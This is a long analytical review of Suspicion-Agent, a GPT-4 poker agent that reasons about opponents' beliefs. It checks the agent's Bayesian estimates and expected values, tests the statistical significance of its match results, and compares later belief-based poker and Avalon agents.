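Even the 37% figure depends on calling rates that may not apply to this hand. They describe what GoodGuy does after the agent checks or calls, but here he acted first, and the agent's notes don't include how he plays in that case. The Bayesian figures therefore show only what follows from applying those rates as the agent did.

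### Recalculating the bluff

The agent expects to win if GoodGuy has a Jack and folds it, which gives a 56% chance of winning (0.7 × 0.8). It assumes that it will win or lose 3 chips, so the expected gain is

0.56 × 3 − 0.44 × 3 = 0.36 chips.

This leaves out GoodGuy's folds with a Queen, even though the agent has just written that he folds a Queen 40% of the time. Those are the folds that matter most to a bluffer. If GoodGuy folds a Jack, he gives up a hand equal to the agent's, but if he folds a Queen, he gives up a better one. Including them with the Bayesian estimate gives

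0.37 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.46

as the chance that GoodGuy folds, and an expected result of 0.46 × 3 − 0.54 × 3, or about −0.22 chips using unrounded figures. The change from +0.36 to −0.22 therefore combines two corrections that work in opposite directions:

| Expected result of raising | Counting only Jack folds | Counting Jack and Queen folds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's card estimate | +0.36 | +0.84 |
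| Bayes' rule | −1.23 | −0.22 |

In either column, correcting the card estimate turns an expected profit into a loss. The agent valued folding at 0 chips and checking at −1.44, so with the corrected estimate it would have folded.

That would have been a bad decision. According to the agent's own notes, folding would lose 2 chips, but the agent left this loss out of the expected result. It also repeated the half-the-pot mistake. Both players had put in 2 chips, and raising would bring the agent's contribution to 4. If GoodGuy folds, the agent wins 2 chips, not 3, and if he calls and wins, it loses at least 4.

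A rough recalculation can correct these mistakes too. Suppose that nobody bets after the public card appears, and treat GoodGuy's occasional re-raise with a King as a call. If GoodGuy has the other Jack and calls, the hand is a draw. If he has a Queen or King, the agent still wins one time in four, when the public card is the last Jack. The results are:

| Plan | Agent's printed value | With Bayes' rule and the actual stakes |
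|---|---|---|
| Raise | +0.36 | 0 |
| Check | −1.44 | −0.63 |
| Fold | 0 | −2 |

Raising is still the best option after the recalculation. It earns nothing on average, but the alternatives are worse with the weakest card in the deck. Further betting could change these values, and they depend on the agent being right about how often GoodGuy folds. Still, a sensible bluff is poor evidence that the agent understood its opponent. Here the agent overestimated both the chance of a Jack and the value of folding, and the first mistake kept the second from making it fold.

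### What would GoodGuy make of the raise?

In answering the second-order questions, the agent also writes that GoodGuy might expect it to raise in the first round 60% of the time with a Jack, 70% with a Queen and 80% with a King. It then concludes that after a raise, GoodGuy would give it an 80% chance of having a King, a 20% chance of a Queen and no chance of a Jack.

This doesn't follow either. Someone who expects the agent to raise 60% of the time with a Jack can't rule out a Jack when it raises. Suppose that GoodGuy has the other Jack, as the agent hopes, and holds the beliefs that the agent attributes to him. Before the raise, he would think the agent had a 20% chance of holding a Jack, 40% a Queen and 40% a King. After it, Bayes' rule would give him 17%, 39% and 44%, so the raise would barely change his estimates.

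GoodGuy might fold a Jack anyway, because it is the lowest card and a raise makes it more expensive to continue. The agent would then win the pot without having changed his beliefs much. Its estimate that he folds a Jack 80% of the time comes from its description of his habits, and it would have calculated the same expected gain if it had expected him to see through the bluff. The idea of making GoodGuy believe the agent has a higher card may have prompted the model to consider raising, but the calculation that made raising look best doesn't include it.

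Other examples in the paper suggest that the added questions do affect the agent's approach. Holding a Jack against an opponent who has just called, the zero-order agent calls, the first-order agent folds, and the second-order agent raises. If the opponent then calls or re-raises, the second-order agent takes this as a sign of strength and folds. This is a reasonable way to bluff, but an agent could do the same using only the rule that players with weak hands fold and players with strong hands don't.

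The agent also doesn't use its beliefs to plan across games. Guo and colleagues limit it to planning one step at a time, and the demo prompts have it calculate the expected gain in the current game. That calculation leaves out any benefit from showing GoodGuy strong hands now to make later bluffs more convincing.

### Can a wrong belief guide a move?

The agent estimated a 70% chance that GoodGuy held a Jack, and it raised. According to its own arithmetic, an estimate of 37% would have led it to fold. But it isn't clear that the agent chose by doing the arithmetic. GPT-4 may have decided that GoodGuy was weak and a raise would scare him, then written numbers that supported this. It included a 14% chance of winning when it calculated the value of checking, yet it listed only draws and losses as outcomes of that plan.

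Changing the numbers in the written estimate and checking whether the agent's move changes would help show whether the numbers affect the move. Guo and colleagues instead removed the questions about the opponent, so their ablation can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the surrounding text.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, came closer to such a test. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card or strategy, from a model's internal activity. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers when asked directly. Sobotka and colleagues then wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal but did not consistently improve their payoffs in repeated two-player games, a three-player form of poker or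 a hidden-identity game called The Chameleon. Written beliefs can therefore change a model's moves without making it play better, even when they are usually more accurate than the beliefs the model would state itself.

Part of the problem was that the models often failed to act well on their beliefs. In the repeated games, which used open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual play about 95% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues found that with the newer GPT-5.4 mini, this gap largely closed in games with two possible actions but reopened in games with three. The agent also had three possible actions in the Jack hand. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) likewise reports that models make poker moves that don't match their stated reasoning.

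The beliefs themselves are often inaccurate. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, note that nobody checked Suspicion-Agent's written beliefs against the correct probabilities when it was first tested. They ran this check on three smaller models in five games, including Leduc Hold'em. They measured how much probability would have to move between outcomes to match the belief a player should hold if the opponent follows a near-equilibrium strategy. On average, the models' beliefs were off by 0.25 to 0.29. The models would have been more accurate if they had ignored everything the opponent did and kept the starting odds, which were off by only about 0.17 to 0.23.

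The Jack hand fits this pattern. The agent's estimate of GoodGuy's card differs from the Bayesian figures above by 0.33, while the odds from the remaining cards alone differ by 0.19. This is one hand and a different model, so it can't show how often Suspicion-Agent makes such mistakes.

A better model might make fewer of these errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' rule. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models still generally violate the rule when they update from evidence in a prompt, and concluded that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates. For Leduc Hold'em, a few lines of code could count the cards and apply Bayes' rule. The code would also need to calculate the payoffs, because with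 only its card estimate corrected, Suspicion-Agent would have folded a Jack that it could have checked for free.

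## Did a second level of belief make Suspicion-Agent a better bluffer?

Suspicion-Agent raised more often and won more chips when it planned with two levels of belief than with one or none. Guo and colleagues conclude that the second level helped it bluff its opponents into folding. But they measured raises rather than bluffs, and the gain from the second level is small enough that it could be luck. The agent's one clear win came against an opponent that never folds, so successful bluffs can't explain it.

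### The matches

Guo and colleagues played the agent against five programs, all of which had trained on Leduc Hold'em:

- NFSP (neural fictitious self-play), a neural network that learns by playing against itself;
- DQN (deep Q-network), a general learning method that estimates how much each action will earn;
- DMC (Deep Monte Carlo), which learns from the final results of games against itself;
- CFR (counterfactual regret minimisation), which repeatedly shifts towards the actions it would have done better to take, so that its average strategy approaches equilibrium;
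- CFR+, a faster version of CFR.

Each match lasted 100 games. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with two levels of belief. The 95% intervals are estimates that assume a typical amount of luck in each game.

| Opponent | Chips won by the agent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | +142 | +44 to +240 |
| DQN | +45 | −53 to +143 |
| CFR | +37 | −61 to +135 |
| DMC | +24 | −74 to +122 |
| CFR+ | −22 | −120 to +76 |

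The main results cover every opponent except CFR+, which appears only in the appendix. The agent's "win probability" there is 100%, which only means that it finished ahead in all four matches. If each match were a coin toss, that would happen one time in 16.

### How much could be luck?

The intervals depend on how much results vary between games. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured this in *AIVAT* over 100,000 games of Leduc Hold'em with nearly the same stakes. The standard deviation was 3.5 chips a game when an equilibrium strategy played itself, and 5.8 when it played an opponent that called or raised at random. The forced bets were slightly larger in Suspicion-Agent's games, so a standard deviation of 4 to 6 chips is a reasonable assumption.

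Luck partly cancels out over many games, so the uncertainty in a total grows with the square root of the number of games. With a spread of 5 chips, the standard error of a 100-game total is

5 × √100 = 50 chips.

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 98 chips. When comparing two such totals, both are uncertain, and the standard error of the difference is

5 × √200 = 71 chips.

| Spread per game | 95% margin for one total | 95% margin for a difference |
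|---|---|---|
| 4 chips | ±78 | ±111 |
| 5 chips | ±98 | ±139 |
| 6 chips | ±118 | ±166 |

Only Suspicion-Agent's win over NFSP exceeds the margin for a single total. The agent may well have been better than DQN, CFR or DMC, but a player of equal strength could easily have matched its results against them over 100 games.

Guo and colleagues also reduced the luck of the deal by having the agent play 50 games, then replay the same deals from the other seat. Poker researchers call this duplicate poker. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing poker programs, recommends it because a better player can lose a short match through weaker cards. The agent won 37 chips from CFR in one seat and 11 in the other. Against DMC, it won 36 and 4.

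Swapping seats doesn't remove all the luck, since players who choose at random may act differently with the same cards. When Burch and colleagues corrected their results for lucky cards, the spread fell by about a quarter to a third. If swapping seats reduces the spread by as much, the margin of error for 100 games is still about 65 to 75 chips, which is larger than the agent's combined totals of 48 against CFR and 40 against DMC.

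### An opponent that never folds

According to Guo and colleagues, NFSP always called and never folded. The best way to beat such a player is to bet strong hands and never bluff. Suspicion-Agent sensibly raised less against NFSP than against CFR, but the 142 chips it won are evidence of good play rather than successful bluffing.

DQN didn't fold either. Together, it and NFSP supplied 187 of the 248 chips that the agent won in the main results.

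Bluffing could have worked against the other opponents. CFR often folded weak hands, and the agent raised more against it. DMC raised with both its weakest and strongest hands, and the agent responded by raising less and calling or folding more. Guo and colleagues take these differences as evidence that the agent adapts to each opponent.

Suspicion-Agent probably does adapt to its opponents to some extent, but its overall percentages could differ between opponents even if it didn't. For example, DQN raised almost every time it had a medium or strong hand, and the game limits the number of raises in each round. That alone would leave Suspicion-Agent fewer chances to raise, and its raise rate was lowest against DQN. A better test of adaptation would compare its early games against each opponent with its later ones, when it had a longer record to study.

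### Adding one level at a time

To test the effect of modelling beliefs, Guo and colleagues ran the agent in each of its three planning modes against CFR and DMC.

| Levels of belief | Chips against CFR | Chips against DMC | How the play differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −94 | −72 | Called and checked most often |
| One | −10 | −26 | Folded most often; raised more than with none |
| Two | +37 | +24 | Raised most often |

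Guo and colleagues explain the pattern as follows. Without a model of the opponent, the agent kept calling with weak hands, which put no pressure on the opponent to fold and led to unnecessary losses. With one level of belief, it folded when it recognised that it was probably behind, but DMC and CFR could exploit this caution by raising with weaker hands. With two levels, it treated a check as a sign of weakness and raised to make the opponent fold.

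The totals rise at each step against both opponents, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Moving from one level to two added 47 chips against CFR and 50 against DMC, both well within the margin of error for a difference, which is about 139 chips. Combining the results against both opponents strengthens the evidence slightly because it doubles the number of games.

| Change | Combined gain | 95% margin | p-value |
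|---|---|---|---|
| From no levels to one | +130 | ±196 | 0.19 |
| From one level to two | +97 | ±196 | 0.33 |
| From no levels to two | +227 | ±196 | 0.02 |

These calculations again assume a spread of 5 chips. If the spread was 6, the margin would be 235, and the full gain of 227 would fall just short of it. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that the questions about the opponent helped the agent win chips. It gives very little evidence that the second level contributed, and the claim about bluffing depends on that level.

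The two-level totals are also the ones reported in the main results, so good luck in those games would have inflated both the agent's apparent strength against CFR and DMC and the apparent benefit of the second level.

### More raises or more bluffs?

Even if the second level improved the agent's results, a higher raise rate doesn't show that it bluffed more. The agent gets a Jack, Queen or King equally often. The three imaginary players below follow simple rules in the first round, and only raises with a Jack count as bluffs.

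| Rule | Share of hands raised | Share of raises that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise with every King | 33% | 0% |
| Raise with every King and Queen | 67% | 0% |
| Raise with every King and half the Jacks | 50% | 33% |

Suspicion-Agent's raise rate doesn't show how often it bluffed. The player who raises most never bluffs, and an agent that starts betting its good hands instead of just calling with them will raise more often and win more chips without deceiving anyone. Some of Suspicion-Agent's extra raises were bluffs, since Guo and colleagues print examples.

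Guo and colleagues released their game records, which include both players' cards. Researchers could use them to compare how often the agent's bluffs made opponents fold better hands when it used one level of belief and when it used two.

In the thesis *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold’em*, Začiragić (2025) logged the actions of DQN and CFR agents and the full game state to see whether the agents bluffed. Začiragić observes that most poker research reports measures such as win rates and overlooks bluffing. The reported results of Suspicion-Agent's matches also use such measures and overlook bluffing.

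The closest thing to a direct account of deception comes from another game, Coup, in which players claim to be characters with special powers and may lie. Guo and colleagues report that Suspicion-Agent worked out which character its opponent lacked, then pretended to be that character to block the opponent's actions. This deliberate misrepresentation apparently succeeded over several rounds. But the example comes from selected games, and Guo and colleagues don't count its successes or compare it with play by an agent that used fewer levels of belief.

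### Reactions or beliefs?

The programs in the ablation had finished training before they met Suspicion-Agent. CFR might fold a Jack to a raise because raises usually come from strong hands in the games it trained on. It would keep folding at the same rate after Suspicion-Agent shows a bluff, because it doesn't learn about its opponent.

One of the second-order questions is therefore rather odd, because the agent has to infer what its opponent believes about how the agent plays each card, and these opponents have no beliefs about the agent's habits. The answer can still be useful if thinking about how a raise looks helps the model guess what the opponent will do. A table of the opponent's past reactions would also help with that guess, and with enough games it would help more.

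In the second-order mode, the agent must also predict how the opponent will react to each plan, so it can include folds when it calculates its chance of winning. The first-order formula leaves folds out and gives the agent no reason to bluff. This difference could explain the extra raises even if the question about the opponent's beliefs had no effect.

Guo and colleagues could have separated these explanations by keeping the question about reactions and removing the one about beliefs. They could also have used an opponent that learns. Any advantage of modelling beliefs should then show in the hands immediately after a bluff.

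### Losing less to an equilibrium strategy

The results against CFR and CFR+ have another problem, because the best possible long-run result against an equilibrium strategy is to break even. An agent that reduces its losses against such a strategy has made fewer mistakes, but it hasn't found a weakness in its opponent.

Extra bluffs don't help much against such an opponent either, since they only break even in the single-bet game described earlier. A player who loses chips to CFR+ can improve without deception, by folding hopeless hands sooner and winning more chips with good ones.

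Most of Suspicion-Agent's improvement against CFR fits this description. It gained 84 of the 131 chips when it moved from no levels of belief to one, the change that made it fold more. That took it from −94 to −10, close to break-even, and the second level took it to +37. The agent must have been lucky to finish ahead if CFR was playing a true equilibrium strategy, but it may have exploited a real weakness if CFR had stopped training too early.

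Guo and colleagues suggest that CFR's weakness was its tendency to fold weak hands. But an equilibrium strategy folds weak hands too, and folding is a mistake only when it happens too often. To show that CFR folded too often, one would have to compare its folding rate in each situation with the rate at which a bluff there breaks even.

According to the abstract, which is worded more cautiously than the main results, the agent cannot beat equilibrium algorithms. The agent's 22-chip loss to CFR+ supports this, although the difference between that result and its 37-chip win over CFR is also small enough to be due to chance.

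### Other language models

Guo and colleagues also ran the agent on GPT-3.5. It lost 200 chips to DQN and 73 to CFR, and won 3 from NFSP and 49 from DMC. Over the four matches, it finished 469 chips behind the GPT-4 version, a gap of more than three standard errors. The prompts were not enough to make a weaker model play well. Guo and colleagues say this is because GPT-3.5 follows instructions less well, struggles with long prompts and reasons less well, including about other minds.

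The appendix adds results for four open models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +142 | +45 | +24 | −22 | +189 |
| Phi3-medium | +36 | +57 | +82 | −14 | +161 |
| Mistral-v2 7B | −10 | +33 | +23 | −66 | −20 |
| Gemma 7B | +10 | +8 | +26 | −72 | −28 |
| Llama3-8B | −61 | −67 | +54 | −103 | −177 |

Phi3-medium did better than GPT-4 against every opponent except NFSP. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues' claim elsewhere in the paper that only GPT-4 plays Leduc Hold'em well. Phi3-medium may have been lucky, since its lead over GPT-4 was never more than 58 chips, but then the 50-chip gain from the second level of belief could also be luck.

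The results against DMC are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4 won by reasoning about beliefs. GPT-3.5, Phi3-medium, Gemma and Llama3 all won more chips from DMC than GPT-4 did, and Mistral won only one chip fewer. If Guo and colleagues are right that GPT-3.5 is much worse at reasoning about other minds, this ability can't have affected the score against DMC much.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* tested language models against the same kinds of program, but without Suspicion-Agent's prompts to consider the opponent's beliefs. Over 100 games, with the seats swapped halfway, GPT-4o won 34 chips from NFSP and 53 from DQN, and lost 43 to DMC and 8 to CFR+. It did slightly better than Suspicion-Agent's GPT-4 against DQN and CFR+, and worse against NFSP and DMC. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

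Llama3-8B appears in both papers and provides a closer comparison.

| Llama3-8B | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Suspicion-Agent's prompts | −61 | −67 | +54 | −103 |
| Without them | −77.5 | −108.5 | −90 | −71 |

The prompts seem to have helped against DMC, where the difference is 144 chips, just over the margin for a spread of 5. The other differences are much smaller, and against CFR+ the model did worse with the prompts. The two groups may also have used differently trained versions of DMC. Suspicion-Agent's prompts also have the model review past games and show it the opponent's cards, so even if the full set of prompts helped, that wouldn't show that the belief questions were responsible.

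### Hiding the opponent's cards

Poker players don't usually see a folded card, so Guo and colleagues also tested the agent without showing it the opponent's card after each game. They added prompts asking it to infer the card from its own hand and the result of the game.

| Match | Cards hidden | Cards shown |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+, 100 games | −42 | −22 |
| DMC, 100 games | +51 | +24 |
| CFR, 50 games in one seat | +16 | +37 |
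| DMC, 50 games in one seat | +18 | +36 |

Guo and colleagues report that the agent played more cautiously and bluffed less when it couldn't see the cards. They argue that this lost it chips against CFR+ but helped against DMC, where it would otherwise have bluffed too much.

This explanation fits the 100-game matches but not the 50-game match against DMC, where the agent won twice as much when it could see the cards. All four differences are between 18 and 27 chips, far too small to need an explanation. The agent's results didn't fall sharply when it couldn't see its opponent's cards, which suggests that it can manage without them, but the test can't show whether bluffing less helped or hurt.

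### How many games would have been enough?

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that 100 games per match "may not be extensive", which they attribute to a limited budget. They defend the results by pointing out that the agent did well against four opponents with different styles, and in both seats when the cards were the same. They consider it safe to say that the agent "can potentially outperform" earlier methods.

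The argument from several opponents has some merit. In the main results, the agent won a combined 248 chips over 400 games, about 2.5 standard errors above zero. If CFR+ replaces CFR, the total falls to 189, or 1.9 standard errors. Either total is reasonable preliminary evidence that the agent plays better than this group of programs on average, though most of it comes from the games against NFSP.

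Neither argument can be used to assess the second level of belief, because Guo and colleagues report no ablation against NFSP or DQN and none with the seats swapped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 50 chips per 100 games, they would have needed about 1,600 games with one level of belief and another 1,600 with two. At nearly a dollar a game, that would have cost around $3,000 for each opponent.

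The evaluation could have saved resources by using AIVAT, a method from Burch and colleagues that removes much of the luck from poker results. After each deal, AIVAT estimates how much the new card helped or hurt the player, compared with the average card, and subtracts this from the final result. It makes a similar correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. The corrections average to zero, so they reduce the noise without favouring either side.

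The method needs only one player's strategy, so it could have used CFR+'s known probabilities without GPT-4's. When Burch and colleagues applied it to an equilibrium strategy playing the random opponent, the spread fell from 5.8 chips to 1.4, making 100 games about as informative as 1,600 without it. The reduction depends on how accurately the method estimates the value of each position, but good estimates are easy to get for Leduc Hold'em because the game is small enough for a computer to solve.

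*PokerSkill* (2026) later used this approach with language models. It tested its agents over 5,000 hands of a larger form of poker and used AIVAT to get the precision of about 150,000 hands. Playing 150,000 hands would have cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each version of an agent. A similar correction could have cut Suspicion-Agent's margin of error for the difference between two 100-game totals from 139 chips to about 40. A real gain of 50 chips from the second level of belief would then have had a good chance of being detected.

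## Have later Avalon and poker agents repeated the gain?

Later agents have not clearly repeated the gain. Since 2025, researchers have built poker and Avalon agents that score better with some kind of belief module, but none of the six projects below tested the effect of removing only the question of what other players think of the agent. The best-supported gains came from equilibrium strategies, expert rules and careful tracking of past events. When one group reran Suspicion-Agent on a newer model, the agent won no more chips at Leduc Hold'em than the same model with an ordinary prompt.

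### A policy that changes after each game

Yu and Feng (2025), in *PolicyEvol-Agent*, kept much of Suspicion-Agent's design and added a written policy that changes over a match. The policy describes how the opponent tends to act with each card and how the agent itself should act. The agent sees the opponent's card after every game, and then updates the policy in three steps:

1. It calculates how often a player has taken each action with each card.
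2. If these frequencies disagree with the current policy, the model looks for the reason in its written reflections on past wins and losses.
3. It revises the policy and uses it in the next game.

Suspicion-Agent has no equivalent of the first step. During a game, the model uses the policy to estimate the opponent's card, then compares the possible actions and chooses one. It also writes a "self-aware" belief about the strengths and weaknesses of its own position. Yu and Feng say they use second-order theory of mind, but the beliefs they list don't include what the opponent thinks of the agent.

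Their formula for the card estimate has a problem if the action in it is the one the opponent has just taken:

P(card | situation) ≈ P(card and action) / P(action | card).

In the earlier example, GoodGuy called 70% of the time with a Jack, and the chance that he had a Jack and called was 0.14. The formula gives 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20, which was the chance of a Jack before he called, so it doesn't show how the agent could learn anything from a call. Bayes' rule instead divides 0.14 by the overall chance of a call and gives 0.37. The language model writes the estimate, so the mistake may not affect play.

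Yu and Feng ran their agent and Suspicion-Agent on the same model, qwen-max, for 100 games against each opponent.

| Chips won against | PolicyEvol-Agent | Suspicion-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | +123 | +96 |
| DQN | +21 | +7 |
| DMC | +12 | +22 |
| CFR | +35 | −15 |
| Total | +191 | +110 |

PolicyEvol-Agent also beat Suspicion-Agent by 41 chips in a direct match. If results vary by about 5 chips a game, as in the earlier calculations, the margin of error is 98 chips for that match and 277 for the difference between the totals. PolicyEvol-Agent may be better, but there are too few games to tell. In the rerun, as in the original results, Suspicion-Agent made nearly all its profit against NFSP.

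The ablation removed one component at a time, again for 100 games per opponent.

| Version | CFR | DMC | Suspicion-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | +35 | +12 | +41 | +88 |
| Without reflection | −7 | −16 | +19 | −4 |
| Without the evolving policy | +6 | −23 | −28 | −45 |
| Without beliefs | −13 | −30 | −21 | −64 |
| Without recommended plans | −21 | −56 | −44 | −121 |

Every reduced version did worse than the full agent against every opponent, but all twelve comparisons use the same three matches by the full agent, so good luck in those matches would produce the same pattern. Removing beliefs lowered the agent's result by 152 chips, which is within the margin of error of 240. That change also removed both the card estimate and the self-aware belief, so even a clear loss would not have shown which of them mattered.

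Yu and Feng also conclude that the agent bluffs, because over 50 games it raised more often than it checked or called when it acted first. This evidence has the same weakness as Suspicion-Agent's raise rate.

### Suspicion-Agent against an ordinary prompt

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more informative rerun in *SAGE*. They ran Suspicion-Agent on DeepSeek v4 flash, with extended thinking turned off, and compared it with the same model given only the rules and the state of the game. The agents played Leduc Hold'em; Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about the hidden dice and challenge claims they doubt; and Goofspiel, in which both players secretly choose a numbered card to bid for each prize.

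Each method played 60 games against each of six opponents. Most of the opponents were language models told to play in a particular style, such as calling too often or folding too easily. The table shows each method's average result per game, including that of SAGE, Chen and colleagues' agent.

| Method | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.78 | +0.22 | +1.44 |
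| Suspicion-Agent | +0.72 | +0.22 | +2.25 |
| Prompt with equilibrium advice | +0.95 | +0.39 | +1.41 |
| Prompt with a belief about the opponent's style | +0.93 | +0.20 | +2.05 |
| SAGE | +1.14 | +0.49 | +2.74 |

In a rerun on Leduc Hold'em, Suspicion-Agent's long chain of prompts did not help, although it used about 14 times as much text as the ordinary prompt. The margin of error for the difference is about 0.7 chips a game, so a moderate benefit remains possible. In Guo and colleagues' ablation, the agent earned about 1.1 chips a game more with two levels of belief than with none. A benefit that large would be hard to reconcile with the rerun, though the two tests used different models, opponents and baseline prompts.

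The Liar's Dice result is less reliable. Each game is worth plus or minus one point, so Suspicion-Agent's reported win rate of 72.7% should give an average of +0.45 points per game, about double the reported average. The mismatch could arise if unfinished games counted as zero.

Suspicion-Agent beat the ordinary prompt in Goofspiel, but players in that game have no hidden cards to lie about, because each can work out which bids the other has left. The benefit probably came from predicting the next bid, much like the advantage de Weerd and colleagues' simulated agents had in Limited Bidding.

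### An equilibrium strategy and a guess about style

Chen and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in identical situations. They therefore calculate two of SAGE's three aids in code and put the results into the prompt.

One aid is a near-equilibrium strategy for the current position, such as "check 99.3%, bet 0.7%". Another is a set of probabilities for the opponent's style, which the code calculates by comparing the opponent's past actions with the typical actions of each style. It combines evidence from the whole match with evidence from the last ten games:

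belief = 0.85 × belief from all games + 0.15 × belief from recent games.

If the estimated chance that the opponent calls too often is 40% based on the whole match and 80% based on recent games, the combined estimate is 46%. The last aid has the model review similar past hands and suggest possibilities it may have overlooked. The style belief describes the opponent's habits and doesn't estimate what the opponent thinks about SAGE.

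Chen and colleagues removed each aid in turn and measured how much the average result fell.

| Aid removed | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Belief about style | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Suggestions from past hands | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

In Liar's Dice, where lying is part of the game, only the loss from removing the equilibrium strategy exceeds the margin of error of about 0.14. The style belief seems most useful in Goofspiel, where predicting a bid matters and there is little room for deception. None of the Leduc losses is large enough to rule out luck. When Chen and colleagues replaced the equilibrium strategy in Leduc with a much less accurate one, SAGE's average fell to 0.83, close to the ordinary prompt's 0.78, even though SAGE still had the style belief.

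The test also favours the style belief because SAGE played against the same six styles that it can recognise. Like Alon and colleagues' depth-0 agents, SAGE seems to have trouble with opponents who aren't on its list. Over 60 games of Leduc Hold'em, it lost about 178 chips to the version of the model that had only the equilibrium advice, far more than bad luck would explain. SAGE consistently classified that opponent as a "maniac", a wildly aggressive player. A player who mistakes strong bets for bluffs will call too many of them, so the wrong belief may have caused the loss, although Chen and colleagues don't test this.

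One of their case studies does show a bluff that follows from a belief. SAGE holds a Jack when the public card is a King, and the equilibrium strategy almost always checks. SAGE bets because of its belief that the opponent is a "nit", a player who folds too often, and it wins the pot. But its estimated chance of a nit is only 17.6%, barely above the 16.7% it would get by guessing evenly among the six possible styles.

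In a further test, the opponent switched after 20 games from tight, aggressive play to calling too often. In Leduc Hold'em, SAGE won 19 chips after the switch, the ordinary prompt won 17, the fixed equilibrium strategy won 15, and Suspicion-Agent won 5. These differences are too small to show that any method adapted better than another.

### Better poker without a model of this opponent

Language models make many mistakes that reasoning about an opponent's beliefs would not fix, such as misreading their own cards. *PokerSkill* reports a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three of a kind but wrote that it had a King and Queen and "complete air", meaning a worthless hand.

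*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (February 2026) sorts such mistakes into three groups: relying on rules of thumb, getting facts about the hand wrong, and choosing an action that contradicts the model's own reasoning. In one example of the third, Qwen2.5-3B writes that its hand is weak and that folding is best, then raises. Better beliefs from a belief module can't fix that, because the model had already reached the right conclusion.

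The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning, then rewarded it for moves that a poker solver rated highly. In Leduc Hold'em, a judge model's score for its use of game-theoretic principles rose from 0.95 to 1.93 out of 2, close to the professional standard. Its score for factual accuracy reached only 1.06, and it still lost 179 chips over 400 games. The model learned to sound like a professional much faster than its play improved, which is a good reason not to judge Suspicion-Agent or ReCon by how thoughtful their reasoning looks.

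Their next agent, ToolPoker, consults the solver during play. The solver returns an equilibrium action, the hand's chance of winning and the likely range of opposing cards. The table shows results over 100 games against each program.

| Qwen2.5-7B | NFSP | DQN | DMC | CFR+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −57.5 | −93 | −73 | −68.5 | −292 |
| ToolPoker | +11.5 | +18 | +1 | −3 | +27.5 |

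The improvement of about 320 chips exceeds the 277-chip margin of error, and ToolPoker roughly broke even with CFR+, as a near-equilibrium player should. The training rewards moves that match the solver's, so the gain comes from better poker. The ablations remove stages of training and don't test any model of the opponent. ToolPoker also wins less by ignoring a particular opponent's mistakes. It won 11.5 chips from NFSP, compared with 142 for the original Suspicion-Agent, although part of that gap could be luck and the two groups may have trained NFSP differently.

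PokerSkill does not use a solver during play. It plays heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, a far larger game in which players choose the size of their bets. Code reads the cards and the betting history, then selects advice from a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, and sets a budget for how much a player should bet or call with each hand. The language model then chooses among the actions this advice allows.

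The opponent was GTOWizard, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium. Each agent that used the library played at least 5,000 hands. Results are given per hand in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets), with one standard error.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
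| Rules with no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

All three models lost less with the library, and the improvement is fairly clear for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. All three also lost less to GTOWizard than did Slumbot, a program that won a major computer poker competition in 2018. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did much better than either, so the model did more than follow instructions.

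That addition probably isn't a model of GTOWizard's habits, because an opponent that plays near equilibrium has few habits to exploit. The library does contain general assumptions about what players hold, such as that someone who called two bets and then checked probably doesn't have a very strong hand, since they would usually have raised earlier. It also recommends bluffing with hands that can't win otherwise and whose cards make it less likely that the opponent has a strong hand. PokerSkill can therefore bluff sensibly without modeling what this particular opponent believes, as the equilibrium bettor did in the single-bet game.

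### Calculating who is evil

GRAIL, the Avalon agent that Rahimirad and colleagues introduced in June 2025, takes most of the reasoning about roles away from the language model. They illustrate the difficulty models have with this reasoning using a puzzle in which two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each pair must contain an evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 they tested missed this and could give every player a 50% chance of being evil.

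GRAIL solves such problems with a factor graph, a network that links the unknown roles to the facts and rules that constrain them. One part of the graph enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. Other parts estimate how likely each player is to be evil from the teams, votes and quest results, using a small neural network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games. An algorithm passes these estimates around the graph until they settle into a consistent set of beliefs.

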